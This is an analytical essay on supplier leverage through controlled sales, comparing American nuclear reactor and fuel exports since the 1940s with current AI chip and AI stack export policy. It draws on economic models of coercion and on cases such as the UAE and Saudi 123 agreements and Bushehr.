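# Supplier leverage through controlled sales: nuclear fuel and the American AI stack

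## Why a supplier might sell rather than refuse

Supplier leverage is the power to change a buyer's behaviour by threatening to withhold or worsen supply. A government that has a powerful technology before others do can refuse to sell it or make a controlled sale, one it allows only under conditions on use, quantity, quality, inspection or return.

Refusing to sell keeps the technology at home until someone else works it out, but it leaves the supplier little to bargain with beyond the promise of a first sale. A controlled sale means handing something over now, but it gives the supplier something to take away later. Much depends on the buyer's outside option, meaning what it could make itself or buy elsewhere if supply stopped. Refusal works well when the buyer can do neither, but if another seller exists, the customer goes to that rival, and the first supplier loses the revenue and any say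 over how the buyer uses what it bought.

The United States has faced this choice with nuclear energy since the 1940s and now faces it with artificial intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China, as ABC News recounts in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Some American officials and companies now argue for selling China chips a step behind the best and selling partner countries complete American AI systems, an approach closer to the old reactor trade. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the seller hands over in each case.

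### From uranium ore to used fuel

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 percent.

The simplest route from ore to electricity has six stages, according to NuclearPolicy101 (2020), a teaching site. Miners dig the ore and a mill concentrates it. A chemical plant converts the concentrate to uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, now mostly by spinning the gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre. A fabrication plant turns the product into oxide powder and then into fuel assemblies, which go into a reactor. Most fuel stays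 there for four or five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, after which operators cool it in pools for about ten years and move it to dry casks. Some countries also reprocess used fuel, dissolving it and chemically separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste.

Enrichment is one of the two steps that lead to a weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, making reactor fuel takes "precisely the same equipment" as making the much more highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235, and loses none of those 7. To reach 4 percent, for reactor fuel, it must remove 825 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 175 atoms. To reach 90 percent, for a weapon, it has to remove only another 167. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore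 done most of the work of enriching to weapon grade before it makes any decision about weapons.

The other is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium forms inside the reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it can also fuel a bomb. Until it is separated, it is dispersed through intensely radioactive material.

A power reactor alone does not give its owner uranium or plutonium in a form usable for a bomb. The fresh fuel is too dilute, and the plutonium in the used fuel must first be separated. Getting enough fissile material is the hardest technical part of building a bomb, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cautions that enrichment and reprocessing both have ordinary civilian uses. A country that adopts them gains the option to build a bomb but has not shown that it wants one.

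A seller can conveniently limit its exports to the reactor and the fuel, keeping the enrichment plants at home and perhaps asking for the used fuel back. This limit works only while the buyer has no fuel-making plant of its own. A buyer that later gets a reprocessing plant from another source already has a stock of plutonium in its used fuel to extract.

### From secrecy to conditional sharing

American policy began with an attempt to keep any nation from controlling the dangerous steps. In 1946 a committee that included Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the public-power administrator David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own all fissile material and the plants that make it. The committee called those plants "intrinsically dangerous operations" (quoted in Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). Bernard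 Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations that June. It let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, and it removed the veto over punishments for major violations. The Soviet Union, already racing to build its own bomb, rejected it.

Congress chose refusal in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made it a crime to export fissionable material or help produce it abroad. The act also banned exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* notes that the restrictions extended to Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and knowledge to the wartime bomb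 project and had been promised shared technology. The U.S. government also tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act, and Britain followed in 1952. Refusal could no longer protect a monopoly. This doesn't show that refusal had failed outright, since no other country had got that far and both had had wartime access to American work, Britain as a partner and the Soviet Union through spies. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describes how President Truman, in his last year in office, appointed a panel under Oppenheimer to recommend a new course. The panel reported in January 1953 that the nuclear threat had changed since 1946.

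Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, drew the conclusion publicly in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), which he gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December. He said that any American monopoly had ended several years before, and that the knowledge several nations now had would reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard the stock and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electric power. He thought one advantage was that work could start before governments agreed on a complete system of worldwide inspection, the point on which earlier talks had broken down.

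An international agency would take years to set up, and the administration did not wait for it. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress allowed the United States to supply nuclear material and technology directly to a country that promised not to use them for weapons or any other military purpose. (Later agreements added stricter terms, including American consent before a buyer enriches or reprocesses.) Congress also let the Atomic Energy Commission share restricted data on reactor development and on "production of special nuclear material", which means plutonium and enriched uranium, but not on the design or fabrication of weapons. Cleary observes that Eisenhower's speech, unlike the 1946 proposals, never mentioned the danger of fuel-making plants, and the statute set no firm limit on sharing the technology for them.

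The Soviet Union already had the bomb and would gain nothing from American reactors, but the United States had a reason to share them with third countries. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* argues that Eisenhower gave up strict secrecy largely because Moscow would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear help of its own. American officials feared a Soviet propaganda victory, above all in the developing world. On this reading, the policy of refusal ended more because a second possible supplier had appeared than because knowledge had spread.

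The internal debate supports this. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that in February 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that dropping the programme would be disastrous for foreign policy, and dreaded what would follow if the Soviets pulled ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought it would be a terrible mistake even to let them catch up. Others had practical objections. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a joint reactor experiment partly because it would give foreign scientists very advanced American designs, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson worried about security and cost. Eisenhower was also unimpressed by the experiment, but he wanted the wider programme to go ahead quickly and told the meeting not to give up America's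 "great lead".

Sales and gifts followed quickly. The United States trained foreign scientists at Argonne Laboratory, declassified hundreds of studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. The Arms Control Association lists the aims as keeping American leadership, reducing Soviet influence and securing foreign uranium and thorium. Preventing the spread of weapons was a condition on the exports, not the main reason for them. That order of priorities is relevant when a modern seller describes a commercial programme as a security measure.

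### The layers of an AI system

The AI stack is the set of layers in a working AI system. Chips are the bottom layer. The next layer up is data centres, which house thousands of chips with memory, networking, power and cooling, and the cloud services that rent them out. Models run on those machines, and applications, such as a coding assistant or a hospital's record system, use the models. A seller can offer one layer or the whole stack.

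A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and the rules for combining them with an input. Training sets the numbers. In the case of a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, uses the current parameters to predict the next word fragment, or token, and measures the error. It then calculates how a small change to each parameter would have reduced that error, makes the changes, and moves on to more text. A common rule of thumb puts the total work at

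operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days if they could share the work perfectly. AI developers therefore want chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once, and the number of chips a buyer can get matters as well as the quality of each.

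Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per use than training it, at about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes that chip about half a second of arithmetic. In practice the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so AI chips carry stacks of fast, expensive high-bandwidth memory. Millions of users and long-running software agents can still keep whole data centres busy. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer's system rewards the better ones, so a chip that is good only at running models still helps to train them.

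Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, a California company that Jensen Huang and two partners founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games, designs the leading ones. It turned toward AI after researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, an image-recognition program. AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China design rivals. Nvidia relies chiefly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its best chips, and TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company, for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Programmers usually use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform, and a firm with years of CUDA code loses time and performance if it moves to another maker's chips.

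The "American" stack depends on Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean firms for its lower levels, so Washington needs their governments' cooperation, or jurisdiction over the firms, to control the supply. Demand is clearly high. ABC News, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in capital in 2025 and that the agency expected a further 75 percent rise in 2026. Manufacturing capacity and memory have both run short.

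### What a controlled sale has to achieve

The case for conditional sales of nuclear fuel or AI technology depends on two claims: that such sales give the seller lasting influence over the buyer, and that they do not transfer the capability the seller wants to withhold.

A seller keeps its influence only as long as the buyer needs its supplies. A reactor needs fresh fuel for decades, and in the 1950s few countries could make it. An AI developer needs newer chips, spare parts and software updates, though people disagree about how badly and for how long. The seller must also be willing to cut off a customer that breaks the conditions of sale, even though it would lose revenue and often good relations with that customer.

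The claim about capability is harder to apply to chips than to reactors. A nuclear exporter can sell equipment for generating electricity and withhold the plants that make bomb material. A chip exporter can't separate civilian from military uses in this way, because the same processors that run a bank's customer service can, in large enough numbers, train a model for an army. But selling a chip doesn't give the buyer the ability to make another one. An American seller who mainly wants to keep China from building its own chip industry may therefore consider a sale safe, while one who wants to keep China from training the strongest models may consider the same sale a mistake. People disagree about Washington's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers partly because some have the first goal in mind and others the second.

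The two claims are also in tension. A product too weak to do harm gives the buyer a strong reason to build its own, so keeping the buyer loyal requires selling a better one, which hands over more of what the seller meant to keep. American officials knew of this danger in the nuclear case almost from the start. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India would turn to weapons once it had some plutonium production. The United States had agreed that February to sell India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor, and in 1974 India exploded a nuclear device.

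## How a buyer's dependence gives a seller influence

Buyers and sellers normally both gain from a trade, but the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade can still give one country power over another, because one may gain much more and so have much more to lose if the trade stops. Hirschman was studying how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade between the wars to get the most leverage over its neighbours (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, 2026). A small country that did most of its trade with Germany would have struggled to replace it, while Germany could have replaced the small country fairly easily.

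In Hirschman's account, a supplier's influence depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how long and painful it would find the adjustment to doing without. A supplier can therefore gain influence by selling something better or by making the alternatives worse. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) models this formally. It defines power as the difference between how well off a buyer is if it accepts the supplier's demands and keeps its access, and how well off it would be with its outside option.

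A supplier usually has no legal authority over a foreign government or firm, so it can only influence them through what they would lose by refusing. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) treats compliance as voluntary for this reason. One of its examples is foreign banks that stop doing business that is legal in their own countries because Washington objects. The banks comply because their American business is worth more to them than the business they give up.

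### What a cutoff would cost

The loss depends mostly on how quickly the buyer could switch and how good the replacement would be. A simple formula, for illustration only, puts the buyer's loss over H years at

C = T·b + K + (H − T)(b − s).

Suppose the supply is worth 10 a year to the buyer after paying for it (b), in any unit of money, and the best substitute is worth 8 a year (s). Switching takes 3 years (T) and has a one-off conversion cost of 5 (K). If the supplier cuts off the supply, then over 10 years (H) the buyer loses 30 while it has no supply, pays 5 to convert, and loses 2 a year for the remaining seven years, for a total of 49. A buyer that is certain the supplier would carry out this threat will agree to any demand that costs it less than 49.

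Now suppose the buyer prepares by testing another supplier's product, training engineers and rewriting some of its software, so that switching would take one year and cost 2. The loss falls to 10 + 2 + 18, or 30. The buyer still buys as much as before, so the trade figures would look the same, but the supplier has lost almost two fifths of its leverage.

Preparing costs money too. If it costs 4 and would save the buyer 19 in a sudden cutoff, and a cutoff is the buyer's only worry, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 4/19, or about 21 percent. At 10 percent the expected saving is 1.9, less than the cost, so the buyer will probably not prepare. At 40 percent it is 7.6. A trusted supplier can therefore have very dependent customers, while frequent threats give customers a reason to become less dependent.

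There is some evidence that buyers behave this way. After Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the much harsher sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by spending more on research and development. That spending may not have succeeded, however, and China was subsidising its chip industry well before the controls. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, identified an earlier turning point in 2018, when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. This appears to have led Beijing to substantially rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

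A buyer may want to prepare even if it never expects a cutoff, because the supplier can use the threat of one to demand things, and a buyer with an alternative will have to give up less. In the extreme case, where the supplier always demands as much as it can get, an unprepared buyer gives up 49. A prepared buyer gives up 30 and spends 4 on preparing, for a total of 34, so the buyer will prepare and the supplier will get 30.

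The supplier can do better by promising to ask for less. Suppose it could bind itself never to demand more than 33. An unprepared buyer would then give up 33, while preparing would bring its total loss to 34, so it stays unprepared. The supplier gets 33 instead of 30, assuming it values what the buyer gives up as much as the buyer does, and the buyer is also slightly better off. Clayton and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. In their basic model of payment systems, every country ends up abandoning the dominant supplier's system for its own, and all are worse off than they would be without coercion.

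The promise is hard to make believable, because once the buyer has stayed unprepared, the supplier could break its word and ask for 49. The three economists suggest that a great power can bind itself by joining international organisations and submitting to their rules, and they see the postwar economic order partly as such an arrangement. If buyers come to doubt the rules, they start building alternatives again.

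In *Beyond asymmetry*, a 1978 essay, Hirschman noted a point he thought his 1945 book had missed. The dependent country often pays much closer attention to the relationship than the dominant country does, so it tries harder to escape than the dominant country tries to stop it.

### Near monopolies and network hubs

A supplier's leverage falls faster than its market share. Economists often model a buyer as dividing its spending among suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. If one supplier has a share w of that spending and then withdraws, the cost of getting the same result from the others rises by a factor of

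(1 − w)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the products replace each other. With σ at 5, losing a supplier that has half the market raises the buyer's costs by 19 percent. If the supplier has 85 percent the rise is 61 percent, at 95 percent it is 111 percent, and at 99 percent it is 216 percent. Most of the damage to a near monopolist's leverage therefore comes from the first small competitor. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a rival with 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure a dominant power can apply. This is less reassuring for a buyer as large as China, since a small supplier could not serve it without expanding a great deal first.

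Edward Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) also argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and counts AI chips as one because Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market. By the arithmetic above, an 85 percent share lets buyers get some chips elsewhere. But Washington's hold is stronger than Nvidia's share suggests, because it depends on the total share under one government's control, and Nvidia's rivals AMD and Google are American too.

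Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman study networks, in which a government can hurt a country it hardly trades with. A payment network becomes more useful as more banks join, so banks tend to choose the same one, and most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers with each other. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others its use, which they call the chokepoint effect.

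To cut other countries off, a country that is home to a hub also needs institutions that can order its companies to do so. The United States had both in banking. It used its position at the centre of the internet to collect huge amounts of information, but it had no institutions for ordering its internet companies to cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Many countries sell oil, for example, so no country can control the trade from a single point. The AI chip trade, which runs through TSMC and ASML, looks much more like banking than oil.

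A supplier that controls several goods or services can threaten to withhold all of them over a dispute about one. Clayton and colleagues see these joint threats as the main source of a great power's economic leverage, and cite China's Belt and Road Initiative, which ties loans to infrastructure projects and trade. A borrower that defaults risks losing the trade as well as the credit. A country that got its chips, cloud services and AI models from one supplier would face a similar risk.

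*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology as a durable form of economic power that tends to entrench itself. This is compatible with the work on buyers who prepare, but only if a substitute takes a very long time to build. Nobody can copy ASML's machines in a year, but whether China can do it in ten is an engineering question that economic theory can't settle.

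### Why friends concede more than adversaries

The size of a buyer's loss does not by itself predict how the buyer will respond. Iraq lost about half of its prewar national product to United Nations sanctions after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but still refused to withdraw. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, its ally, to stop new settlement building in the West Bank and Gaza. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused a freeze and lost the June 1992 election, a defeat that American and Israeli officials attributed to his refusal. In August Yitzhak Rabin's new government accepted the terms.

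Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) opens with these two cases and attributes the difference to what each government expected to happen afterwards. A country that gives in to an adversary loses what it concedes and also looks weaker in the many disputes it expects to follow. A country that gives in to a friend worries much less about later disputes. Using the numbers above, suppose a buyer would lose 30 by meeting a demand and 49 from a cutoff, whether it is the seller's ally or adversary. An ally might add 5 to the 30 for the damage to its future position, making 35, and would comply. An adversary that adds 25 would refuse, because its total of 55 exceeds 49.

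Drezner's paradox is that governments are more willing to threaten adversaries than allies, even though threats against adversaries win little and threats against allies win a lot. Governments accept more harm to themselves when sanctioning an adversary because its loss seems like a gain. They threaten an ally only when it would suffer far more than they would. Drezner therefore expects sanctions between adversaries to be frequent and expensive, and threats between allies to be rare.

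Two cases can't establish this, and these two also differ in other ways. Saddam Hussein had no voters to fear, and giving up Kuwait was a far bigger concession than pausing construction. But Drezner also tested the idea statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and found strong support for it. American nuclear diplomacy shows a similar contrast between Taiwan, which depended on American protection and gave way, and India, which did not.

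If Drezner is right, China's dependence on American chips should give Washington less influence than the same dependence would in a friendly country such as Japan. China's leaders expect a long series of disputes with the United States, so they have reason to treat any concession as an invitation to further demands, and to accept large losses to avoid making one.

Successful threats are also easy to miss. A buyer that would rather concede than lose its supply will tend to do so before the cutoff, so the cutoffs that make the news mostly follow failed threats. Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). In a review of the research, *Global Economic Sanctions* (2024), Drezner reported that economic coercion works more often than scholars used to believe, but that its side effects are also much larger than they thought.

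### Whether the seller would carry out the threat

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses those sales and may also lose other customers who fear being cut off too. The buyer knows this, and if it thinks the supplier is only 50% likely to follow through, the most it will give up to prevent a cutoff is half of 49, or 24.5. Preparing for a cutoff lowers that maximum to 15.

Usually a government makes the threat but a company would lose the revenue, so the company can lobby against a cutoff. The lost orders may also go to makers of substitutes. In industries with large economies of scale, such as chipmaking, those orders help the substitutes improve, so each cutoff tends to weaken the next threat. The supplier avoids these losses if it never has to carry out the threat.

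The buyer may have something to withhold in return. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, by Fishman's figures, and American industry needs them. *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), an essay by Farrell and Newman in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the United States is now learning what it is like to be the target of such pressure. Farrell's newsletter post *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. When each side can hurt the other, the size of one side's loss does little to predict who will give way.

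A rival also uses what it buys to compete with the seller for other customers. In *The Great Game* (2026), Clayton and colleagues model two great powers that sell inputs to each other while both try to influence the rest of the world. Their main example is the sale of American chips to China, which earns money for American chipmakers and may help them grow. The chips also help Chinese firms make AI products, which they sell to countries that might otherwise depend on American ones. If the Chinese products are good, those countries have less to fear from losing access to American AI.

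In the model, restricting sales to the rival makes sense when the two powers' finished products are close substitutes and the restricting power's product is attractive to third countries. If the products do different jobs, both powers do better by trading freely and concentrating on profit. This matters for American policy because Washington wants influence over both China and third countries, and a chip sale that increases one can reduce the other. An important limitation is that each power starts with a fixed amount of the input, so the model can't show whether withholding chips would push China to make more of its own, which is the main worry of people who favour selling them.

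### Fuel burns, but chips keep working

The formula assumes that the buyer loses all benefit as soon as supply stops. This is roughly right for goods that the buyer uses up. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two and eventually shuts down without it. The operator can delay this with a stockpile, which is practical because nuclear fuel takes up little space. In the example, a stockpile that lasted one year would cut the loss from 49 to 39, before counting the cost of the stockpile.

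Because chips are durable, a buyer that loses its supplier can keep using the chips it has and loses only replacements and additions. Suppose chips last five years and the buyer replaces a fifth of them each year. After a cutoff, it loses a fifth of its computing in the first year, two fifths in the second and three fifths in the third. With the same numbers as before, its losses over those three years are 2 + 4 + 6, or 12, instead of 30. The total loss falls from 49 to 31, about as much as it fell when the buyer prepared, even though this buyer did not prepare.

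A cutoff of new chips harms some buyers more than others. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans can carry on with old chips for years, but a company trying to build the world's best AI model has to keep up with competitors who are buying more. If those competitors double their computing power every year, a company that started level with them and then lost its supply would have one eighth as much after three years. The threat of a cutoff is therefore much stronger against a buyer in this race than against one that only wants a working service. Buyers in the race also have the strongest reasons to find another supplier.

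Many durable products need supplies that the buyer has to keep replacing. A country that builds a nuclear reactor commits itself to buying fuel from some supplier for decades. Chips need much less from their maker once they are running, and an old chip with old software still does useful work. Renting computing power or using a model on the provider's machines is closer to buying fuel, except that the customer cannot stockpile the service and loses it on the day the provider switches it off.

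## The conditions attached to reactor and fuel sales

Before an American company can sell a power reactor or its fuel abroad, the buyer's government has to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out what the agreement must contain, so officials call it a 123 agreement. It sets the conditions for whatever American firms later sell the country, but does not commit the buyer to order anything. The agreement often lasts 30 years, and some of the conditions continue after it expires.

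The president sends the signed agreement to Congress with an assessment of how it meets the nine nonproliferation criteria in Section 123, as the Arms Control Association explains. Congress has 90 days to review the agreement, which takes effect unless Congress blocks it with a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents usually need two thirds of both houses.

### From signature to used fuel

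The buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those with no American content, unless it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the reports by counting and sampling material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The buyer also promises not to use American supplies, or anything it makes with them, for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.

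Each reactor and fuel shipment then needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gives Washington further chances to stop the trade. The buyer must guard the fuel properly and needs American consent to transfer it to another country, enrich it further or reprocess it. A buyer that gets permission to separate plutonium also needs approval for where it stores the plutonium.

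These consent rights follow the material. If an American company supplied the reactor, the rights cover the plutonium that forms inside it, even when the uranium came from Kazakhstan and a Korean factory made the fuel. The influence they give Washington depends on how it uses them. For example, a 1988 agreement gives Japan standing permission to reprocess spent fuel at agreed plants without asking about each batch.

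If the buyer explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium the buyer made with them. This would be hard to enforce, because nobody can ship a working reactor home, and moving used fuel takes heavy shielded casks and the cooperation of a government that has just broken its commitments. A threat to stop supplies is more believable.

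Most of these terms date from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the earlier rules, a buyer promised peaceful use, and any inspections covered only what the United States had supplied. India's 1974 test exposed the weakness of those rules. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and nobody was inspecting the reactor that had made the plutonium.

Congress responded by requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities as a condition of further exports. It gave existing customers about two years to comply, which started a long quarrel with India over fuel that the United States had already contracted to supply. It also told the president to renegotiate older agreements, and it required exports to stop if a non-weapon state tested a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement. The president can waive that cutoff only by a public decision, which makes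 the threat more believable than one that depends on a president choosing to act.

The same law promised that the United States would be a reliable supplier to countries that met the conditions. It also called for talks on an international fuel authority, which never came into being. Customers had reason to doubt the promise of reliable supply, because Congress had just changed the terms of sales they had already agreed to.

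### What the Emirates gave up

American consent rights cover only material with some American connection, so a country that accepts IAEA safeguards can build its own centrifuges and enrich its own uranium without American consent.

The United Arab Emirates closed this gap in its 2009 agreement. It promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, whoever supplied them, and to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared activities. If the Emirates broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand its supplies back. American officials and members of Congress began calling these terms the "gold standard".

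The Emirates gave up the option to enrich uranium, but it had no enrichment programme and no plans to start one. A country with a handful of reactors can buy fuel for much less than it would cost to make. In return, the Emirates got a quick path through Congress and a good reputation with other suppliers. That December it ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. Their design used American technology, so the sale needed American permission.

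An agreed minute attached to the text also entitles the Emirates to ask for new terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable ones. That right now matters because of Saudi Arabia. Its talks with the United States had failed repeatedly since 2009 over enrichment, reprocessing and the Additional Protocol, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

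The United States and Saudi Arabia finally signed in July 2026. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), describes a 30-year agreement that could allow uranium enrichment inside the kingdom, depending on a two-year joint study of its commercial viability. Washington negotiated its own safeguards arrangement instead of requiring the Additional Protocol. The arrangement covers only installations under the agreement, not other plants that Saudi Arabia might build later. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, according to Zengerle's *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), but AGSI expects the agreement to take effect this month.

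President Trump has also said that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. This is an example of the joint threats that Clayton and colleagues describe. It could also make buyers wonder what else Washington will ask for after they sign.

The Saudi case suggests that the Emirati terms were more a bargain that suited one buyer than a standard. A government that wants to keep the option to enrich will demand much more in return for giving it up, and Washington decided it would rather have the sale than insist. The administration argues that taking part gives it more influence over the Saudi programme. A November 2025 declaration, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), made American companies the kingdom's "partners of choice".

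### Taking back the used fuel

American agreements normally leave used power-reactor fuel with the buyer, subject to American consent rights. A stricter condition, called take-back, returns the used fuel to the supplier. This removes the plutonium in the fuel from the buyer's territory, and the buyer is often glad to be rid of the waste. Around 2010, only Russia could offer the whole service, from fresh fuel to final removal, according to the essay *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management*.

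The amounts are easy to estimate. A 1,000-megawatt reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If it runs for 90 percent of the year, it produces

3,000 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 985,000 megawatt-days.

A tonne of modern fuel yields about 50,000 megawatt-days before the operator replaces it, so the reactor discharges about 20 tonnes a year. Around 1 percent of that, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. A year's used fuel therefore contains about 25 significant quantities.

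Figures for Iran's Bushehr reactor give much the same result. Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reported in *Lo que falta en las conversaciones entre Estados Unidos e Irán* (2026) that the reactor had produced 7,851,750 megawatt-days of heat. Rasanah's *Iran's Nuclear Dust Clouds US Radioactive Diplomacy* gives an average of 0.25 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Multiplying the two gives 1,963 kilograms of plutonium, or about 245 significant quantities. That is just under 1 percent of the weight of the plant's 210 tonnes of used fuel, although some of the plutonium is still in the reactor.

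A government would find it hard to steal this plutonium secretly, because spent fuel assemblies are long, heavy and intensely radioactive, and inspectors can count them. The first fuel for Bushehr came as 180 assemblies weighing 82 tonnes in total, or about 455 kilograms each. After use, an assembly holds perhaps 4.5 kilograms of plutonium, so two are enough for a significant quantity. The greater danger is that a government expels the inspectors and reprocesses the fuel openly, as North Korea did in 2003. If the supplier takes back spent fuel, the government would have less to reprocess.

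Take-back limits how much spent fuel a buyer holds, but it can't bring the stock close to zero while the reactor runs, because fuel has to cool before anyone can move it. Russian officials planned to leave Bushehr's fuel in Iran for three years first, according to Dawn. A reactor that discharges 20 tonnes a year would then have 60 tonnes waiting even if the supplier always collected on time. That fuel would contain about 600 kilograms of plutonium, or 75 significant quantities.

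Taking back spent fuel is harder politically than financially, because the supplier has to persuade its own public to accept foreign nuclear waste. The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, a joint study with Russian scientists, estimated that long-distance transport would cost $70 to $200 a kilogram and 50 years of dry storage $100 to $300. The total for 20 tonnes is $3.4 million to $10 million, around a tenth of the cost of the fresh fuel. A country with few competitors could charge much more, and people in the industry had discussed prices of $1,000 to $1,500 a kilogram.

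### The return clause at Bushehr

West German builders began the Bushehr plant, on Iran's Gulf coast, in the 1970s and stopped after the 1979 revolution. In 1995 Russia agreed to complete one reactor for about $800 million and to supply its fuel for ten years. In a secret protocol, Russia also promised Iran a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, according to Chuen's *Russian Nuclear Exports to Iran*, an analysis from early 2003. After American protests, Russia promised to supply only the reactor, its fuel and training. That change probably did more for nonproliferation than any later term of the fuel contract, because it kept Russia from selling Iran an enrichment plant.

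Russia also promised Washington that it would take back the used fuel, but it had not secured Iran's agreement. Digges (2002), of the environmental group Bellona, reported that Russian atomic energy ministry documents leaked to Greenpeace in mid-2002 showed that the ministry had no legally binding arrangement for the return. A deputy minister had said that the original contract provided for the return, but the ministry prepared new documents and expected Iran to sign them by the end of August.

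Iran had still not signed in September. Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* reports that in late December the Russian minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, concluded an agreement with Iranian officials but did not sign it. Much of the argument was about money. Customers normally pay to have used fuel taken away, but Bellona reported that Russia would have to pay Iran.

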